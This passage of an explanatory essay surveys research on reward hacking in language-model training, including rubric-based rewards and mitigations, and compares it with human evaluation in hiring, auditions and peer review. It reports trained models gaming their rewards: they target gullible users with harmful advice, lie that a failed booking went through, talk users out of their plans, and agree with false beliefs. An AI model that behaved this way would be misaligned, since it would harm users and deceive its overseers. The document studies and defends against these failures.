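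Williams and colleagues tested what happens when a few users reward bad advice. In one of their environments, a user with a problem such as gambling or heavy drinking talks to a chatbot therapist and wants to hear that the habit is fine. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote background notes for these simulated users, and another language model scored each reply as the user would. Most users preferred honest advice, and the rest, whom the researchers call gameable, gave high scores to encouragement of the habit. The notes described gameable users as easily led by the chatbot and the others as independent.

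When only 2% of users were gameable, the trained model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users and to behave properly with everyone else. The researchers wrote two cases that differed only in the user's character traits to illustrate this, and the model gave harmful support in one and appropriate advice in the other.

The amplification formula shows why a small minority of gameable users is enough for a model to learn to give them harmful replies. In an invented example, the base policy gives a harmful reply once in 1,000 conversations. Gameable users, who make up 2% of all users, reward that reply 1 point more than a proper one, and the rest reward it 1 point less. If the model can't tell the users apart, the average reward gap is −0.96, and training makes the harmful reply rarer. If it can tell them apart, each group has its own gap. At $\beta = 10$, training multiplies the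 odds of a harmful reply to a gameable user by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so 96% of the replies to these users are harmful. Harmful replies to the other users practically disappear. Fewer than 2% of all replies are harmful, and average user satisfaction is higher than before training.

The model could also learn to distinguish gameable users without a description of them as gullible. In further tests with equal numbers of both kinds of user, the notes differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for gameable users and blue for the rest. The model learned this pattern faster than when the notes mentioned gullibility, and Williams and colleagues suspect that mentioning it had made the model more careful. In another test, the opening messages were identical and there were no notes, so the model had to work out during the conversation what kind of user it had. It gave harmful replies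 to 75% of the gameable users and 20% of the others.

People also tailor their behaviour, as when a dishonest salesman chooses his customers. But the salesman plans this, usually has to overcome his conscience, and can serve only so many customers. Here, no one intended the targeting. It resulted from a training signal that scored each reply on its own, and the same model served everyone.

No real people took part in the experiment, and the researchers decided in advance that some users would reward harmful advice. It shows how training affects a model if such users exist, but not how common they are. Williams and colleagues defend the set-up by arguing that even a tiny share of such users would be enough for a model to learn to give harmful advice, which the 2% result supports.

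The result also depends on who rates the answers. Hired annotators who compare answers to strangers' questions reveal nothing about themselves, so a model can learn to exploit weaknesses they share but cannot learn to target individuals. A weakness found in only a few raters is therefore much more serious for a product trained on its users' thumbs-up clicks than for one trained on paid comparisons. Annotators who write their own prompts fall in between, since the model can learn something about them from the conversation.

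### A warmer manner and wrong answers

The previous sections assumed that training can increase a cue without changing the rest of the answer. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* that this assumption can fail even when no one rewards wrong answers.

Researchers took 1,617 conversations between people and ChatGPT and told GPT-4o to rewrite the 3,667 replies in a warmer style while keeping the meaning and the facts. They then trained five models, from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o, to imitate the rewritten replies. The trained models and the original models answered the same questions on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

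The warm models made more mistakes on all four. Their error rates were 7.4 percentage points higher on average, or about 60% more errors than the original models. The increase was larger when the user expressed sadness or a wrong belief, and smaller when the user deferred to the model.

| What the message added to the question | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
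| Deference to the model | 5.2 |
| An emotion (happiness, sadness or anger) | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A wrong belief | 11.0 |
| A wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

In one example, a user who is feeling down asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm model says it is sorry they feel down and agrees that the Earth is flat.

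The study's abstract gives an increase of 10 to 30 points, which the Oxford Internet Institute's announcement, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (2026), reports as 10 to 30 per cent more mistakes. Neither range describes the average across the models, which was below 10 points in all four subjects, though particular models may have reached 10 points on particular questions. The published version also has a more cautious title than the preprint, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), with "can" in place of "makes".

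Retraining alone did not cause the loss of accuracy. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, the models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher to 13 points lower than the originals'. Shorter answers did not explain the loss either, since the gap was still 7 points after the researchers adjusted for length. The warm models mostly kept their knowledge, doing about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics, except for the smallest model, which lost 8.6 points on one test.

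The warm models' errors seem partly similar to human behavior. People soften hard truths to keep a relationship pleasant, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned this habit from human writing. But the warm models also gave more wrong answers to plain factual questions where no one's feelings were at stake, whereas a doctor who learns to be friendlier does not start getting such questions wrong.

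Training a model to be warmer probably makes it less accurate because one set of weights produces every answer. The amplification formula treats each prompt separately and changes an answer's probability only according to its own reward, but real training on conversations about one subject also changes answers on others. A developer could therefore measure the reward gap for warmth on each kind of prompt, find it harmless on all of them, and still end up with a less accurate model. Checking the training examples would not help much, because the researchers had already instructed GPT-4o to keep the rewritten replies accurate and checked a sample of 50.

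The experiment trained models by imitation instead of with a reward, so it can't show how much accuracy a model loses when raters favour warm answers. With reward training, the loss could be smaller if the reward also covers accuracy, or larger if raters forgive friendly mistakes. Ibrahim and colleagues present the withdrawn GPT-4o update as an example of the same trade-off in a deployed product, but that update changed too many things at once to confirm the mechanism.

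### Errors that only the automatic judge makes

A lecture audience makes only human errors, but a reward model also makes errors that raters don't, and a policy can exploit these just as easily as the shared ones. Bharadwaj's reward models favoured padding that most people rejected. In Wang's experiments, two reward models learned from the same comparisons, yet training the same starting policy with each one produced opposite habits.

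Such an error can matter even if it affects almost no answers at first. Suppose one base answer in 10,000 has an odd feature that no person would care about but that makes the reward model score it 1 point too high. Training raises the share of these answers to about 3 in 10,000 at $\beta = 1$ and to 69% at $\beta = 10$. The policy must produce such an answer before training can reinforce it, so the number of attempts matters. A round of 160 conversations has less than a 2% chance of containing one, while a set of 60,000 answers would contain about six.

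The closest human comparison is teachers' cheating in the Chicago schools. The machine that scored the answer sheets could not tell a pupil's marks from a teacher's, and teachers exploited this. Someone who knew the pupils would not have made that error for long. People therefore also take advantage of a mechanical judge when they have one. Research on ratings by live audiences doesn't show this because no machine came between the performer and the audience. The Chicago teachers knew exactly what they were exploiting, whereas the developer of a reward model may learn which feature was exploited only by reading the answers after training, if at all.

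A second automatic judge does not necessarily prevent manipulation. In another of Williams's environments, a user asks for help with a booking, and the booking tool fails without the user seeing it. Plain training on user feedback taught the model to claim that the booking had gone through. The researchers then had GPT-4o-mini read each conversation and remove the harmful ones from the training data. The model stopped lying about the booking and instead learned to talk the user out of it, for instance by raising doubts about the weather at the destination. Users might have fallen for this too, so the filter was not solely at fault, but what it missed determined which form of manipulation the model learned.

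The remedy for an exploited error depends on its cause. A developer can find the cause by showing raters the trained policy's highest-scoring answers next to ordinary answers from the base policy. If raters prefer the high-scoring answers, the error is in their judgment, and the findings about human evaluators apply. If they prefer the ordinary answers, the error is in the reward model, and the developer can add new human comparisons of the high-scoring answers and retrain it.

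Researchers found test score inflation by comparing state results with results on an exam that nobody had a reason to teach to. A developer can run a similar routine check by keeping a measure of quality out of training and comparing its rise with the rise in reward, as Wang and colleagues did. If the measure is used in training or to decide which version to release, the policy will gradually adapt to it too.

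### What a trainer can do that a university cannot

Almost everything covered so far makes judging a model riskier than judging a person. But the trainer has some advantages, and the experiments in this section depended on them.

Developers can return a model to an earlier version, which a university cannot do with a lecturer. Ibrahim and colleagues saved copies of their open models at eight points between half a pass and ten passes through the training data. Warmth rose steeply during the first two passes and then levelled off, so further training added little. With such copies, a developer can find the point at which accuracy began to fall and go back to an earlier one. OpenAI began withdrawing its GPT-4o update within days of releasing it. But a developer must first notice a problem, and OpenAI's own evaluations had looked good.

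A trainer can also train two copies of the same model and vary only one thing. The warm and cold versions of Ibrahim's open models began as identical copies and were trained with the same settings, differing only in the style of the training replies. The researchers could therefore attribute the extra errors to the warm training data and not to training in general. Marsh and Hocevar had to guess what their teachers would have done without the ratings. A developer who suspects that thumbs-up data causes flattery can train one copy with it and one without, and compare the two. This is expensive for a large model, but it isolates the effect of the feedback, which researchers studying people mostly could not do.

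Unlike a job candidate, who remembers an earlier interview, a model with fixed weights can take the same test repeatedly without learning from it. The developer can therefore ask it the same question 100 times with one detail changed, which is how the paired cases exposed the targeting in Williams's experiment. Its behaviour can still change within a conversation. The model that had to identify gameable users from the conversation alone did so without further training, so paired tests need conversations of several turns as well as single questions.

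It is harder to know which detail to change. A tester who varied the user's age, income and gullibility would have missed a model that responded to favourite colours. Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity also missed the behaviour, since the model trained with 2% gameable users scored the same on them as the original. Mixing ordinary safety data into the training, up to three quarters of the total, improved the scores on those tests but did little to reduce the harmful replies. Asking the model to reason before replying did not help either. Its written reasoning nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user, much as Wu's raters gave plausible reasons for choices they had not made.

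It is better to look at the training conversations, because the model learned what to respond to from them. A random sample of 150 conversations has a 95% chance of including at least one from a group that makes up 2% of users. One bad reply will look like an isolated mistake, so a reviewer who finds one should rerun the same message with the user's notes replaced by someone else's. If the bad reply disappears, something in the notes triggered it, and the reviewer can remove details one at a time to find out which.

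The last advantage is the penalty for moving away from the base policy, which limits how far a model can adapt to its judges. In the invented cases above, strengthening the penalty by lowering $\beta$ from 10 to 1 reduces the share of harmful replies to gameable users from 96% to about 0.3%, and the answers with the odd feature stay rare. No similar control limits how far a teacher may depart from an earlier style. But the penalty restrains improvements as well as faults, and Gao and colleagues found that in their setting it worked no better than stopping the training early.

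A strong penalty for moving away from the starting model can also preserve that model's faults. In the environment where users asked about politics, Williams's starting model already tended to agree with the user, and feedback training made this worse. A strong penalty would have kept the model close to its sycophantic starting point.

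## Using rubrics and checklists as the reward

Penalizing a policy for moving away from the base policy doesn't correct the judge's faults. Employers have tried for decades to make interviewers better judges, because a charming candidate can easily win them over in an unplanned job interview. Structuring the interview is the remedy with the most evidence behind it.

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, summarised 85 years of research on hiring. They estimated the correlation between interview scores and later job performance at 0.51 for structured interviews and 0.38 for unstructured ones. Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that these estimates were too high and revised them to 0.42 and 0.19.

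The dispute was about a statistical adjustment. An employer sees job performance only for the people it hired, most of whom did well in the interview. Because their interview scores are similar, the correlation between score and performance shrinks, so researchers adjust it upwards to estimate the correlation among all applicants. But many studies test an interview on existing employees who were hired without it. Their scores vary almost as much as applicants' do, so these studies need little adjustment. Sackett and colleagues objected that earlier reviewers had adjusted them as heavily as the rest.

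The revision lowered both figures and widened the gap between them. If interview scores and performance both follow bell curves, a correlation of 0.42 means that the higher-scoring of two candidates is the better worker about 64% of the time, compared with about 56% for a correlation of 0.19. Most of these studies measured performance by a supervisor's rating, which charm may also raise. That should favour unstructured interviews, if anything, but their correlation was still much lower.

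In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same questions. Interviewers score each answer separately on an anchored scale, which describes what a poor, an average and a good answer contain. They then combine the scores by a fixed rule instead of forming one overall impression.

These rules limit what can sway the interviewer. Fixed questions stop a candidate from steering the conversation to a hobby the interviewer shares. An anchored scale ties each score to what the candidate said, and separate scores make it harder for one good impression to raise all the others. A charming candidate may still gain a little on each answer.

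The usual comparison of two model answers already has the first of these features, because both answers respond to the same prompt, but it lacks anchored scales and separate scores. A rubric supplies both, and it also means the judge no longer decides how to weight the criteria. In Feuer's experiment, naming the criteria still left the weighting to the judge.

### A reward made of criteria

Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, distinguish fixed principles that apply to every prompt from criteria written for one prompt. The experiments below all use criteria for individual prompts. During training, a language model called the verifier reads each answer and marks each criterion as met or not met, and a formula turns the marks into a reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*,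 give it as

$$R = \frac{\sum_{w_k>0} w_k\, g_k + \sum_{w_k<0} |w_k|\,(1-g_k)}{\sum_k |w_k|}$$

Here $g_k$ is 1 if the verifier finds that criterion $k$ holds and 0 if not, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Criteria with negative weights describe faults, so an answer earns their weight by avoiding those faults. The reward lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose a user asks how to treat a small burn, and the rubric has ten criteria of equal weight. Nine are for mentioning specific points, such as cool running water, removing rings or when to see a doctor. The tenth is for making no false statements. A long answer covers all nine points but also recommends holding ice on the burn, which can damage the skin. It scores 0.9. A short answer that covers the five most useful points and makes no false statements scores 0.6.

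By the amplification formula, with a difference of 0.3 and $\beta = 10$, training makes the long answer about 20 times as likely relative to the short one as it was before, even though the verifier has made no mistake. For the short answer to score higher, the accuracy criterion would need more than four times the weight of each of the others.

Even then, an answer that contains one false statement has already failed the accuracy criterion, so further errors don't lower its reward. With equal weights, an error-free answer gains 0.1 by adding a required point and loses 0.1 only if the addition is false, so adding it raises the expected reward unless the model is certain to get it wrong.

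### Training with a weak and a strong verifier

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI separated errors by the verifier from faults in the rubric. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, separately on about 12,500 medical prompts and about 19,800 science prompts. For each subject, they ran the training once with GPT-4o-mini as a weak verifier and once with GPT-OSS-120B as a strong one.

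Three newer models, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, formed a reference panel that graded the same answers against the same rubrics but never influenced the training. The panel is a better judge, though still imperfect. On a separate set of medical and science answers, its members agreed with human experts about as well as experts usually agree with each other.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had just begun to credit on 300 test prompts. The exploitation rate is the share of these new credits, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. A credit that even one member accepted is not counted, so the rate probably understates the problem.

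| Subject and verifier | Agreement with the panel on the untrained model's answers | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Medicine, strong | 92.1% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science, weak | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Science, strong | 92.1% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

In medicine, a nine-point difference in agreement thus separated a policy whose new credits were mostly false by the end from one whose new credits were mostly earned. The rates describe new credits only, so 65% does not mean that two thirds of the total reward was false. Part of the 39% at the start must be ordinary verifier error, which would appear even without learning. The rise is the evidence of learning. The policy may find more ways to earn false credit, or it may run out of real improvements, so that false credits make up a larger share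 of the new ones.

The rate also rose by about 25 points with policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters. Larger models wrote better answers by the panel's standard, but their new credits became less trustworthy at a similar pace.

Results on HealthBench, an outside test made up of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, were consistent with the panel's. The policy trained with the weak verifier rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then lost about a fifth of that gain by step 450. The policy trained with the strong verifier reached 0.319 and stayed near it. The weak verifier's own reward kept rising throughout the decline, so a developer who watched only the training reward would have had no reason to stop training.

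### How an answer earns credit it does not deserve

The researchers collected 53,447 false credits from the four runs and had GPT-5.4 describe the reason for each. The reasons fell into three groups of similar size.

1. In 36.0% of cases, the criterion required several things and the verifier accepted some of them. If the rubric asks an answer to recommend cooling a burn and covering it, an answer that only recommends cooling may pass.

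2. In 34.6%, the verifier treated something unstated as stated. A rubric may require the answer to say that facial burns need a doctor, and the verifier may infer this from a general remark about seeking help.

3. In 29.4%, the verifier matched the topic or a related idea instead of the exact claim. One medical criterion asks for the statement that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass in pregnancy. A paragraph on how pregnancy changes the blood could pass without saying so.

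The weak verifier gave about seven times as many false credits as the strong one, yet the mix of reasons for the errors was nearly the same for both and hardly changed during training. Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the mistakes come from checking rubrics in general rather than from one model's weaknesses. This is plausible, but one model wrote all the diagnoses and a smaller model from the same company sorted them, which may have made the mix look more uniform than it was.

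A charitable interviewer makes similar mistakes when a fluent candidate half-answers a question. But each of Mahmoud's medical policies received about a million scores, with 16 answers per prompt and five passes through the medical prompts.

### Why judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model

A perfect verifier would not fix the burn example. To test for faults in the rubric itself, Mahmoud and colleagues had the three panel models compare the untrained medical model with the one trained under the strong verifier, on 500 prompts. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when judging by the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when judging without it. The judges and the two models were the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes from the rubric.

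The judges without the rubric also scored each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities.

| Quality | Untrained model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubrics explain this pattern fairly well. Criteria that require something to be present carried 90.2% of the weight, and criteria that require an error or fault to be absent carried 8.6%. Training raised the share of presence criteria satisfied from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria satisfied fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers, such as advice to consult a doctor, which are among the easiest things to add to any medical answer. The share of those criteria satisfied rose from 25.6% to 60.4%.

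The average answer also grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Answers that met more of the presence criteria contained more false claims, but the share of their claims that were false was about the same. The model apparently made more errors because it made many more claims, not because it became more careless with each one. A patient who acts on one false claim can still be harmed, even if the rest of the answer is accurate.

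The judges without a rubric were also biased. Their instructions told them to rate an answer that lists many items and gets several wrong below a shorter accurate one, which explains some of their preference for the untrained model. This bias is a weaker reason to doubt the scores for factual correctness. Judgments with and without the rubric conflicted less on HealthBench prompts, where 22.5% of the rubric weight concerns the absence of faults. Among pairs with a clear winner in both comparisons, the trained model won with the rubric and lost without it in 33% of cases, compared with 70% on the original prompts.

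The overall score still fell less with a strong verifier than with a weak one. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, it fell by 0.95 points in medicine with the strong verifier and 2.26 with the weak one. In science, the drops were 0.31 and 1.65. Each setting had only one training run, so the exact sizes could change with another.

### Making criteria hold together

Mahmoud and colleagues blame criteria that are missing from the rubric, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) blames adding up the points for each criterion. An answer that misses the one decision that matters can then make up the lost points with easy extras. For example, an answer that sends an emergency patient home can regain points by reminding them to drink water, though a doctor would not accept that as making up for the error.

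The study trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and scored their answers to medical questions in two ways. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria for each question, the kind of score that training raises. Appropriateness is the score on a smaller set of criteria that physicians agreed on and that were not used in training, such as whether an emergency referral is clear and not buried in text. For the smaller model, ordinary rubric training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In reply to "My baby has a fever", the trained model wrote about 10,900 characters and failed both physician criteria.

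The researchers could see the incentive before any training by editing the untrained model's answers to 300 medical questions and recording how many points, out of 100, the reward changed. They compared the ordinary sum with two alternatives. The first sorted the same criteria into a few groups, with their wording unchanged, and gave credit for a group only if all its criteria held. In the second, ProRubric, a model rewrote each group as a short description ending in a failure clause, a condition such as delaying urgent care that voids credit for the whole group.

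| Edit to the answer | Ordinary sum | Same criteria in groups | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless risky test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
| Delete the most important advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |

Harmless rewording changed each reward by about 1 point, so only larger changes mean much. Under the ordinary sum, an answer could score more than 6 points higher after losing its most important advice and gaining the name of a relevant item.

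Grouping works because it changes what each criterion pays. If the criteria in a group are met independently, with probabilities $p_j$, the gain from raising the chance of meeting criterion $i$ is

$$\frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i} = \frac{W}{W_{\text{total}}}\prod_{j \neq i} p_j$$

where $W$ is the weight of the group and the product runs over its other criteria. Take a group of three equal criteria: a correct decision about urgency, which the model gets right 20% of the time, and two easy reminders, which it includes 90% of the time. Under the sum, an improvement on any of them pays 1 unit. In the group, an improvement on a reminder pays 3 × 0.2 × 0.9, or 0.54 units, while an improvement on the urgency decision pays 3 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 2.43. The hard criterion becomes the most profitable one to work on.

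ProRubric raised appropriateness from 26.0 to 36.8 in the smaller model and from 29.5 to 45.8 in the larger one, without losing coverage. Grouping the original criteria raised it to 34.9 in the smaller model. More obvious fixes did little. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and removing that of formatting criteria gave 25.3. Halving the maximum answer length gave 27.1, so length was not the main cause. A stronger penalty for moving away from the base policy restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

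Requiring every criterion to hold was not essential, though. A version that gave partial credit for each group scored 36.3, and a verifier that read the whole checklist and then gave one score from 1 to 10 reached 36.7. The verifier's result fits poorly with the analogy to interviews, where structure works partly because separate scores are combined by a fixed rule. Separate scores protect an interviewer from being swayed by one strong impression, but a policy trained on them also learns which points are easiest to earn.

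ProRubric recovered less than two fifths of what rubric training had lost, and its answers were still about three times as long as the untrained model's. It adds the groups' scores together, so extra material still raises the reward. Outside medicine, the evidence that rubric training made answers worse is mixed. Two judges compared science answers without using a rubric. Among the answers on which it had a clear preference, one judge preferred the untrained model to the model given ordinary rubric training 1.2% of the time, and the other did so 90.3% of the time. In writing, both judges preferred the trained model.

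### Attacking the rubric before the policy does

Neither grouping nor better verification catches a fault that no criterion mentions. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) looks for such faults before training begins. One language model writes a deliberately bad answer meant to satisfy the rubric. If the verifier gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms that the fault is serious, another model rewrites the rubric to catch it. The method accepts the rewrite only if the bad answer loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for at most seven rounds per prompt.

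In their example, a user asks for the capital of France, and an answer says that it is Paris and that Paris is in Asia. The original rubric checks only the capital, so the answer gets full marks. The repaired rubric adds the missing check.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested their rubrics, generated by a small Gemini model, on pairs of answers for which the better one was already known. The rubrics scored the better answer higher in 77.1% of pairs, compared with 70.1% for rubrics that the same model wrote in one attempt and 74.0% for the best rival method. The rubrics grew only slightly, from an average of 4.36 to 4.66 criteria on one test set. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacker only described possible faults without writing an answer that contained them, so asking a model to criticise its own rubric works much less well than trying to cheat it.

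Training on the repaired rubrics gave the best results in 13 of 15 comparisons across three small models, though some margins were tiny. On one standard test with a correction for length, the newest model won 42.4% of comparisons after training on the repaired rubrics and 42.2% after training on the best rival rubrics. Unlike Mahmoud's team, the researchers did not measure exploitation during training. They treat the gains after controlling for length and style as indirect evidence of less reward hacking, which is reasonable but weak. The method also depends on a model to confirm each fault, and a mistaken confirmation becomes a new criterion.

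This repair is in some tension with ProRubric, the attack method, which calls for small, separate criteria. Such criteria are easier to check and would remove many of the errors in which a verifier accepts an answer that meets only half of a double requirement. But when points are summed, splitting one requirement into two also lets an answer earn half the points by meeting only one of them. A developer could keep the criteria small for checking and group them when assigning the reward.

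### Changing the criteria or stopping in time

A model trained on a fixed rubric can learn to game its criteria. To make this harder, in *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) drop a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. All the answers to a prompt at that step are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable.

The average effect on the reward is nil, since every criterion is dropped equally often and the training method rescales the rewards anyway. What changes is the noise. If the method drops each criterion with probability $f$, the variance of an answer's advantage over the other answers to the same prompt is

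$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\delta_k$ is how far the answer's mark on criterion $k$ lies above or below the group's average. Suppose two answers each lead by 3 points, one through a single criterion and the other through three criteria worth 1 point each. The sum is 9 for the first and 3 for the second, so the signal for the one-trick answer is three times as noisy. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and not as an established explanation.

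They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored the answers on outside tests. With no criteria dropped, Claude's score for the 8-billion-parameter medical policy peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising to 72%. The table shows results for the 8-billion-parameter policies with about half the criteria dropped.

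| Subject and method | Best score from the stronger judge | Average score late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, half the criteria dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, half the criteria dropped | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout barely changed the best score and slowed the decline that followed. In medicine, dropping 20% to 50% of the criteria was at least as good as dropping none, while dropping 60% was slightly worse, probably because too few criteria remained to cover the question. Dropping similar criteria together did even better, because near-copies of a dropped criterion could no longer reward the same trick. Each condition was run only once.

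The table also shows that stopping full-rubric training at the right moment would have beaten dropout. The full-rubric policies at their best scored higher than the dropout policies late in training, by 10 points in science. But it is hard to find that moment without using a stronger judge to grade every checkpoint, and the judge in this experiment cost about 20 times as much as the verifier.

Mahmoud and colleagues propose a signal that needs no outside judge, which they call the self-internalization gap. The policy first writes ten answers to each test prompt with the rubric in view. The researchers then calculate how probable the policy finds the same answers with and without the rubric, and average the difference per token:

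$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \left[\,\ln \pi(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt}) - \ln \pi(\text{token} \mid \text{prompt and rubric})\,\right]$$

The gap is normally negative, since answers written for a rubric are more probable when the policy can see the rubric. It moves towards zero as the policy learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. Under the panel's grading, the untrained medical model scored 0.75 with the rubric in view and 0.25 without it, so it had plenty of room to learn. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the rubric above 0.38.

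The gap tracked the panel's score in all four runs, with correlations between 0.91 and 0.97. Under the weak verifiers, the gap peaked in mid-training, within 100 steps of the panel's peak, and then stalled or reversed. Across the three sizes of medical policy trained with the weak verifier, stopping training at the gap's peak lost at most 0.13% of the best panel score, while stopping at the verifier's peak lost 0.45% to 1.81%.

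The gap is therefore an easy way to detect a bad verifier, but it doesn't detect a bad rubric, because it measures how well the policy has learned the rubric, including its faults. Under the strong verifiers, the gap kept improving to the end of training, yet judges without a rubric preferred the untrained model. A developer who relied on the gap would keep training and get longer, less accurate answers.

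### What coaching teaches a candidate and a policy

Careers advisers teach candidates to answer interview questions in a fixed order: the situation, the task, what they did and how it turned out. This makes candidates easier to score, and a weak candidate can use it to make a thin story sound complete. But candidates still need a story, and learning to organise their experience around what the employer wants to know is a useful skill.

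A rubric can do the same for a model. Under the strong verifier, Mahmoud's policy improved on the outside medical test, and its answers covered more of what patients should hear. But a candidate has limited time to speak and an interviewer who may grow impatient, while an ordinary rubric sum doesn't penalize long answers unless someone writes a criterion for length.

Anchored criteria, with a verifier strong enough to apply them, are the part of the interview remedy most worth borrowing. Adding up separate scores needs more care, and how much depends on what the criteria ask for. A developer can check this before training with the editing test. They take a few hundred answers from the base policy, name an extra item in one copy of each, delete the main advice from another, and score both copies with the proposed reward. In medicine, naming an item raised the reward about a third as much as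 adding real but unrequested content. In writing, it did not detectably raise the reward, and the ordinary sum raised appropriateness by 16 points.

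## Hiding misleading cues from the judge

A rubric directs the judge to what matters, while blinding hides cues that sway the verdict but have no bearing on quality. A well-known example is the orchestra audition held behind a screen.

### Auditions behind a screen

Until the 1970s, music directors largely handpicked players for the great American orchestras, often from the students of a few teachers. None of the five highest-ranked orchestras had more than 12% women until about 1980. During the 1970s and 1980s, most major orchestras opened their auditions to far more candidates and put a heavy cloth or partition between the player and the jury. Some also rolled out a carpet to muffle footsteps, which can reveal a candidate's sex.

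To find out whether screens helped women, Goldin and Rouse (2000), in *Orchestrating Impartiality*, collected audition records from eight orchestras, covering 7,065 musicians and 588 rounds. The simplest comparison suggested that screens hurt women. In preliminary rounds that led straight to a final, women advanced slightly more often than men when there was no screen, but 4.8 percentage points less often when there was one. Goldin and Rouse suggest that blind auditions attracted more women who were less qualified, but they could not confirm this from their data. They therefore compared the results of musicians who had played both with and without a screen. The table gives the share who advanced, or won in finals, and the number of attempts.

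| Round | Women, screen | Women, no screen | Men, screen | Men, no screen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preliminary, no semifinal | 28.6% of 112 | 19.3% of 93 | 20.2% of 247 | 22.5% of 187 |
| Semifinal | 38.5% of 65 | 56.8% of 44 | 36.8% of 68 | 29.5% of 44 |
| Final | 23.5% of 17 | 8.7% of 23 | 0% of 12 | 13.3% of 15 |

According to the paper's conclusion, the screen raised a woman's chance of advancing from certain preliminary rounds by 50%, which matches the rise from 19.3% to 28.6%, and made her several times as likely to win a final. The raw counts for finals are four wins in 17 attempts with the screen and two in 23 without it. In semifinals the screen hurt women, possibly because juries that could see the players were using that round to bring more women into the final.

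After adjusting for the year and other differences, Goldin and Rouse estimated that the screen helped women, relative to men, by 11 percentage points in preliminaries and 33 in finals. The standard errors were 6.7 and 18 points, so both 95% intervals include zero. The estimated effect on being hired was about 1 point, with a slightly larger standard error.

The paper's abstract acknowledges that some estimates are imprecise and that one points the other way, but the 50% figure became famous without these caveats. Pallesen's critique, *Orchestrating false beliefs about gender discrimination*, notes that only one p-value in the main table is below 0.05, and that correcting for the table's eight tests raises it from 0.042 to 0.33. The statistician Andrew Gelman could not work out at first where the 50% came from. According to Hot Air (2019), he later found it and objected that the conclusion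 gave no standard error. Goldin replied in The Japan Times (2019) that the figure comes only from people who auditioned both ways and applies only to certain stages.

The critics are right that the study's results are compatible with both a large benefit to women and no benefit, so the 50% effect doesn't justify using blinding in model training.

### Reviewers assigned at random

Peer review offers better evidence, because organisers can randomly decide which reviewers see the authors' names. In *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, Uchida (2025) randomly assigned 245 reviewers at a neuroscience conference to see the names or not, and sent each of 657 submissions to two reviewers from each group. The reviewers scored a two-page summary of each submission from 1 to 10.

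| Applicant | Average score, names visible | Average score, names hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Not a student | 6.26 | 5.92 |
| Student | 5.73 | 5.74 |
| From a top-20 institution | 6.41 | 6.12 |
| From a lower-ranked institution | 5.62 | 5.59 |

Hiding the names didn't change students' scores, but it removed a bonus that senior applicants had been getting. The gap between the two groups shrank from 0.53 to 0.18. After a correction for testing four traits, the p-value is 0.07 for that change and 0.18 for institutions, so the evidence is weaker than the abstract suggests. The estimates for gender were too noisy to draw a conclusion from. However, if the conference had used only blind scores, students would have been about 1 point less likely than others to get in, instead of 12.

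Uchida also counted citations five years later. Blind scores predicted them as well as the other scores did. She could rule out a loss of more than 5 citations per accepted paper, compared with an average of about 26 per submission. The names had apparently given reviewers little useful information beyond what was in the text.

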